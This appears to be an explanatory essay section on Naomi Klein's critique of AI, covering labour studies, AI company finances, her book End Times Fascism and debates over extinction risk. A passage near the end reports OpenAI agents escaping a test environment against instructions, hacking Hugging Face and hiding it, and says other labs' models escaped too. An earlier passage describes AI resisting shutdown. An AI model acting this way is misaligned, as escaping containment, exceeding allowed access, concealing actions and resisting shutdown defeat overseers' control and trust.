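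### Work and government

Klein expected any relief from boring work to benefit employers more than workers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their working time, and most spent it on other work. Their earnings and recorded hours hardly changed, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

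Chatbots therefore neither destroyed these jobs nor gave workers more free time. Denmark's strong unions and generous safety net should make it one of the easier places for workers to share in the gains. But the 3% time saving is small, and part of it may have gone into better work or been an overestimate, so the study doesn't show that employers kept the benefit.

Young workers in the United States may have done worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) analysed records from the country's largest payroll company. It found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little. Technology companies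 were also cutting back in this period after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The study allowed for shocks that hit a whole company, but it was not an experiment and cannot fully exclude other causes.

Both studies are old by the standards of AI. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and the American records end in mid-2025. Workers then mostly used AI to answer questions or draft text, whereas agents can now complete long tasks on their own. The small effects in Denmark are therefore weak evidence of how AI is affecting workers in late 2026.

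In government, the best-known measurements also concern office work. The British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no good evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and saving time on emails does not necessarily shorten queues for the public.

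Klein attacked the promise that AI would help politicians make wiser decisions, which even a large saving would not test. A dispute at Utrecht University is more relevant. Jan Broersen had argued that chatbots could lead to more ambitious climate policy by better informing citizens and politicians. DUB's *AI as a climate ally?* responds that climate denial comes from people's identities and interests, not from ignorance, and that a chatbot's owner can change its answers. It gives the example of Grok, which at first kept to the scientific consensus on climate change but became more receptive to denial after it was modified.

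The reply is probably too pessimistic about citizens. In a 2024 experiment with about 2,200 Americans, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Facts can change some false beliefs. But Klein's objection was mainly about politicians, and a politician who votes the way a donor wants may have no false belief to correct.

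### Does anyone want the product?

In the February interview, Klein said that "the market is not liking their product". She argued that people love free ChatGPT but would not pay what it really costs, and that businesses were not getting the efficiencies they had been promised. She said AI companies had therefore turned to governments, which she called "marks", meaning the victims of a con.

Anthropic's accounts contradict much of this. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the previous quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. The loss was about 3% of revenue, so customers paid for nearly all of the company's operating costs.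 Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that can be converted into shares. Anthropic is only one company, but the IEA also found that major AI providers had reported a fivefold rise in revenue over a year.

Klein's point about efficiency holds up better. Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but it doesn't show that they gain from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Many firms may be paying for AI because they expect it to help later or fear falling behind. However, the survey came out in February 2026, before much of that year's revenue growth.

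A product can also be in real demand while the companies that sell it are in a bubble. Britain's railway investors lost fortunes in the 1840s, though the country went on using railways. In October 2026, Klein and Astra Taylor warned of such a bubble in AI. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Taylor, a co-founder of the debtors' organisation the Debt Collective, called the industry's debt financing "circular" and its building programme redundant, and said it risked a crash like that of 2008.

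Financing is circular when suppliers give their customers the money to buy from them. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, and they spread losses if one company fails. They are less worrying when the customer has a lot of revenue from outside the circle, as Anthropic now does.

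Anthropic's future commitments are the better reason for concern. Fortune put them at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company is betting on growth. Its revenue grew by 47% over the previous quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year and the commitments would look manageable, but they would be ruinous if growth stopped.

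The comparison with 2008 depends on who would bear the losses. Technology companies paid for much of the early building from their own profits, so a crash would have hurt mainly their shareholders. The IEA now says that the investments have grown too large to fund from profits alone and need money from capital markets. As more of the money comes from lenders, a failure could do more damage to banks, pension funds and the public. This makes Taylor's warning more plausible, but does not show that a crash is likely.

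Doctorow (2025) went further in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, agreeing with a student's summary that a third of the stock market was tied up in seven AI companies with no way to become profitable. If the seven were the technology giants that then made up about a third of the US market, they were already very profitable, though mostly from products other than AI. Anthropic, which depends on AI alone, has since had a quarter with an operating profit.

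Taylor said she and Klein would want to use a crash as reformers used the Great Depression, to demand a transformation of public services. But Klein's argument about ownership does not depend on a crash, and it is stronger without her claim that nobody wants AI, because if the product had no market there would be little new wealth to dispute. A private company that takes in $17 billion in three months is much closer to what she warned about in 2023.

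## What does Klein say about AI doom, and how do critics answer?

Klein's essay appeared amid warnings about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Three weeks after the essay, hundreds of researchers and executives, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

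Summaries of the essay contain almost nothing about AI doom. *Klein on the climate crisis and AIs role* mentions only the four promises. The gloomiest passage in *Tech CEOs are hallucinating* quotes Klein calling the present "capitalism's techno-necro stage", but the dispossession she expected to follow doesn't require AI to escape its owners' control.

### End times fascism

In April 2025, two years after her essay on AI, Klein and Astra Taylor published an essay in The Guardian about what they called end times fascism. Klein discussed it that spring with the journalist Cerise Castle. She thought billionaires understood that pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate crisis had put the world in "unparalleled peril". She was distressed that they took the apocalypse almost for granted, and were building bunkers and betting on it. She mentioned AI as a threat to jobs, but her list of dangers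 did not include an AI that escapes human control.

The essay grew into a book, *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*, published on 15 September 2026. In The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), Taylor described end times fascism as an alliance of three groups. Religious fundamentalists who helped elect Donald Trump want to hasten a violent Armageddon so that Jesus will return. Tech accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible and delight in the thought that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, might take over. Ethnonationalists see immigration as a threat to their existence and want to fortify the border and hoard resources. All three believe that this world is finished and that their own group will survive.

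They agree on little else. *Défaire le fascisme de la fin des temps* (Guillaud, 2026), a long French summary of the book, gives the example of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who detests the "psychopaths" of Silicon Valley. Klein and Taylor think such quarrels could break up the alliance. They also stress that its true believers are a minority and most people who voted for Trump wanted better jobs and lower prices.

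Klein told The Intercept that the groups share a story in which a "beautiful, glorious golden city" rises out of the worst things possible. Her first example was a video Trump shared of a rebuilt Gaza with a Trump Tower. Her second was Altman, whom she paraphrased as saying that he is summoning a digital god, and that covering the world with data centres and speeding up the climate crisis is acceptable because utopia will follow. She said the story leads people to embrace the worst and "not fear what we should fear".

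This combines criticism of two kinds of talk from AI companies, promises and threats. Klein attacked the promises in 2023, and on her page for the book she also attacks the threats, writing that tech oligarchs "tell us they are summoning demons with their machines". In the story of the golden city, the threat and the promise support each other. People can't object to the upheaval because it is coming anyway, and they shouldn't because it leads to paradise. Either way, the public has no say, and the people building the machines become the most important people in history. *They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them* (Alvarez, 2026), a November interview with the book's two authors, gives their view of how the story really ends: "They're not going to get their paradise, but they can damn well cause Armageddon".

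The criticism fits some people much better than others. In the religious version, the catastrophe is necessary, because without Armageddon there is no second coming. Altman, as Klein presents him, argues instead that a large benefit justifies some damage. Engineers who flood a valley to build a dam reason the same way, and they may badly misjudge the damage, but they do not long for the flood. AI executives also usually promise abundance for everyone. The idea that only a few will enjoy it comes from Klein's older argument about who owns the technology, so that part of the shared story is only as strong as that argument.

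### The danger Klein fears most

In February 2026, Klein said the dystopia she had most feared was the combination of the most lethal technologies with "glitchy tech". She was speaking on a podcast by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, two of the best-known critics of AI hype. The episode, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *How the War Department Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2026), was about the Pentagon's decision to give its staff Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Klein noted that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons had expired a few days before, and that the keepers of the Doomsday Clock had cited the spread of AI in the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces when they moved it closer to midnight.

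Klein's argument was partly about responsibility, because an officer who bombs a building on a machine's recommendation has an excuse that one who chose the target alone lacks. She thought AI had already given Israel's army this excuse in Gaza, where she considered its AI targeting far from precise. She also pointed out that the people who build these systems do not understand how the systems produce their outputs. She called for a new disarmament movement against weapons, concentrated wealth and concentrated control of technology.

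Researchers who work on existential risk share many of these worries, including opaque systems, armed forces that hand over decisions to AI, and companies racing each other. But Klein mainly fears an AI that is bad at its job. These researchers fear that too, but they are more afraid of an AI that is very good at pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. Keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions would help with both problems. Making AI more reliable would help with the first but might make the second worse, because people give more power to machines that seldom fail.

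### The reviews

Reviewers argued most about the word "fascism". McManus (2026), in *Boom, Boom, Boom…A Review of Klein and Taylor's End Times Fascism*, found the analysis generally sharp and the book an important call to action. He began with its weak points, complaining that few books that use the word go deeply into the scholarship on it, though he thought Klein and Taylor did better than most. They take their definition from the historian Robert Paxton, who described classical fascism as a mass party of committed nationalist militants in uneasy collaboration with traditional elites. AI executives fit this definition better as the elites than as the militants, since many have no obvious attachment to a nation.

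Pothast (2026), in *The end times will continue (until morale improves)*, has no patience with this debate and thinks interviewers who fixed on the word were avoiding the book. She reports that Klein and Taylor expected differences from the 1930s, when fascists promised their followers a future. In Klein and Taylor's account, the new fascists offer only a place in the bunker, and only to a few. Pothast says this gives them hope, since most people enjoy life on Earth and want to keep living here. The book supports this with interviews with organisers, such as those opposing Musk's supercomputer in Memphis.

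*Can We Survive Naomi Klein's Depiction of 'End Times Fascism'?*, Josephine Lee's review for the Texas Observer (2026), called the book too bleak and unfocused. She thought Klein and Taylor struggled to connect its sections, unlike Klein in *The Shock Doctrine*, and failed to tie the different groups back to Trump and the state, which leaves readers unsure whom to resist. According to Guillaud, Klein and Taylor would rather fight the systems that concentrate power than the individuals who hold it. That explains their approach but doesn't make it any clearer whom readers should resist.

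Lee thought the section on AI supported the thesis best. She describes it as being about companies that destroy jobs and the planet's habitability for profit. Klein could have written that in 2023, and its truth doesn't depend on whether any executive ever mentioned the apocalypse. The best-supported part of the book therefore seems to be the part that relies least on the new theory.

### Why build something that might kill everyone?

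On 9 September 2026, six days before the book came out, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The technology journalist Brian Merchant interviewed Klein and Taylor that week. In *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, Merchant (2026) asked why companies that believe their products might exterminate humanity are still building them.

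Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, told Dan Kagan-Kans for Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that people new to the subject usually conclude that the executives are either "complete psychopaths" or don't really believe what they say. In Klein and Taylor's theory, the executives have also accepted the end of the world because they expect to come out on top.

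A more ordinary explanation is that the companies are in a race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaders of one company put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if they keep building and 12% if they leave the field to less careful rivals. By their own estimate, quitting would make the world more dangerous. They might all prefer that every company stop, which would lower the chance to 1%, but none of them can bring that about alone. People who stand to become very rich have a strong incentive to overrate how careful they are. Still, leaders who reason this way can be sincere without wanting the apocalypse, and the remedy would be a rule that binds every company at once.

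### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Many of Klein's allies think talk of extinction is advertising, and Merchant calls it "doom marketing". Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, explains that a product that could end the world must be very powerful, which is what a company wants investors, customers and governments to think. Two weeks later, Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argued that the story was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI in position for maximum profit. A related charge is "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it.

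Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, answers that hype about AI does not rule out real danger, just as the false alarms in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" did not mean there were no wolves. Many who warn about AI are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers who do not profit from its sale. Some of Phillips' examples are weaker than others, though. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned about risks to banking systems, not extinction. Phillips accepts this, and argues only that the dangers could be far greater than the sceptics allow.

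Climate change, Klein's own subject, gives a good reason to doubt the argument from marketing. It is real, even though companies that sell solar panels profit from warnings about it. Coxon gave up a job to make his warning, which shows that he was sincere. His resignation is therefore slightly better evidence than an executive's speech, though he could still be wrong.

Talk of doom is also a strange way to advertise AI, because some of the industry's most powerful backers hate it. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named "existential risk" as an enemy of progress, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics", which are concerns of Klein's.

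The journalist Garrison Lovely used that manifesto in a Jacobin cover story in early 2024 that urged the left to take the risk seriously. Lovely argues that companies will spend whatever they can to build an AI that could do any job, because it would be capitalists' ideal worker: it would need no wages or breaks and could not join a union. Many researchers expect that such an AI could then speed up AI research itself and lead to systems far more capable than people. These systems might resist being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while they are still running. But Lovely notes that they may not need to resist, since companies are already good at continuing with risky things that the public would like them to stop. When friends on the left say that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, Lovely is not reassured, because a system that already puts profit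 before safety is the last one that should be building a superintelligent AI.

Lovely thinks the division that matters is between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more human. Klein and most of those who warn about extinction would be on the same side. Klein's book describes the tech accelerationists, who celebrate the prospect of a machine takeover, but that description does not fit people who are trying to prevent one.

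### What has AI actually done?

Merchant accepts that AI systems have hacked other companies, but he blames the people who "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to" do so.

One of the incidents that Phillips links to Coxon's resignation is hard to reconcile with this. A swarm of OpenAI agents escaped the company's closed test environment, got onto the internet against explicit instructions, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

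People built these agents and ran the test, and OpenAI is responsible for an environment that failed to contain them. But nobody told the agents to go online, and their instructions forbade it. Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something its makers did not intend. Someone can blame the company and also worry about what its agents do.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own models had also escaped containment and reached outside networks during testing.

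None of these incidents comes close to human extinction. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked how AI would cause it, and whether a robot was supposed to set up a secret lab and make a virus. That is a fair question, and figures like Hubinger's 10% are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. But the incidents do establish that capable systems sometimes do harmful things against instructions, which is an early step in the argument for AI doom and can no longer reasonably be called science fiction.

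### Does the left dismiss AI?

A wider argument about the left and AI was already under way when the book appeared. In early 2026 Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, that left-wing intellectuals had talked themselves into ignoring AI. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1 as saying that a chatbot only predicts or rearranges words. He replied that how a chatbot works doesn't show how much it matters, and compared the claim to conservatives' old point that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. To predict the next word across a huge range of texts, a system may have to build some representation of the world the texts describe. Developers now also train models to give answers that people prefer and to work through problems step by step.

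Kagan-Kans also found a contradiction in the view that bosses are replacing workers with machines that cannot do the work. He argued that if AI is fake, the left can only wait for the bubble to burst.

He named Bender, Hanna and Doctorow, but not Klein, and the charge fits her only in part. In 2023 she thought AI could help to end poverty in a better society, so she was not calling it fake. She came closer to that on Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, where she said that military contracts were a bailout for an industry whose customers "don't even wanna use it to make shopping lists", and that AI was not getting better at avoiding hallucinations. Her case for a disarmament movement doesn't depend on either claim, because weapons that work are at least as good a reason for such a movement as weapons that don't.

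Merchant replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, and described Transformer as a newsletter of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on existential risk. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy, who runs the campaign group TechEquity, summarised Merchant's case that the left "actually owns this space right now" and called it persuasive. She could cite as evidence her own coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer groups in California. But she mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. She thought the public had turned against AI largely because the industry behaved so badly, and that the left had no story of its own to offer, since it talked about algorithmic bias and corporate power while people were worrying about their children, their relationships and what it means to be human.

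Bracy also thought it made little political difference whether AI was about to match human intelligence, because AI was already changing society. That is true of laws on surveillance or layoffs, but less so of a law that limits how capable AI may become, which only makes sense to people who think the capabilities are real.

Her most practical evidence came from a conference in New Orleans, where people from across the "Bernie-to-Bannon" political range, including religious leaders and parents whose children had been hurt by AI, agreed on a joint declaration. Klein had recommended something similar in 2025, when she told Castle that Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley betrayed voters who did not want machines to replace them, and that the left should win over some of those voters.

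### Sanders's ban

Senator Bernie Sanders shares both sets of concerns. Bracy credits him with being far ahead of his colleagues on the economic and human effects of AI, and he also takes the warnings about superintelligence literally. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Phillips, they planned to ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime, and seek international treaties, perhaps like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Under such a law, American companies could no longer justify building superintelligence by saying that a more reckless American rival will build it anyway, and treaties could do the same for foreign rivals.

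Deciding what to ban is difficult. The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that this would criminalize today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

Even a perfect ban would not address Klein's complaint about ownership, since the same companies would keep their existing systems, data and profits. Public ownership, meanwhile, would not make a superintelligence that nobody can control any less dangerous.
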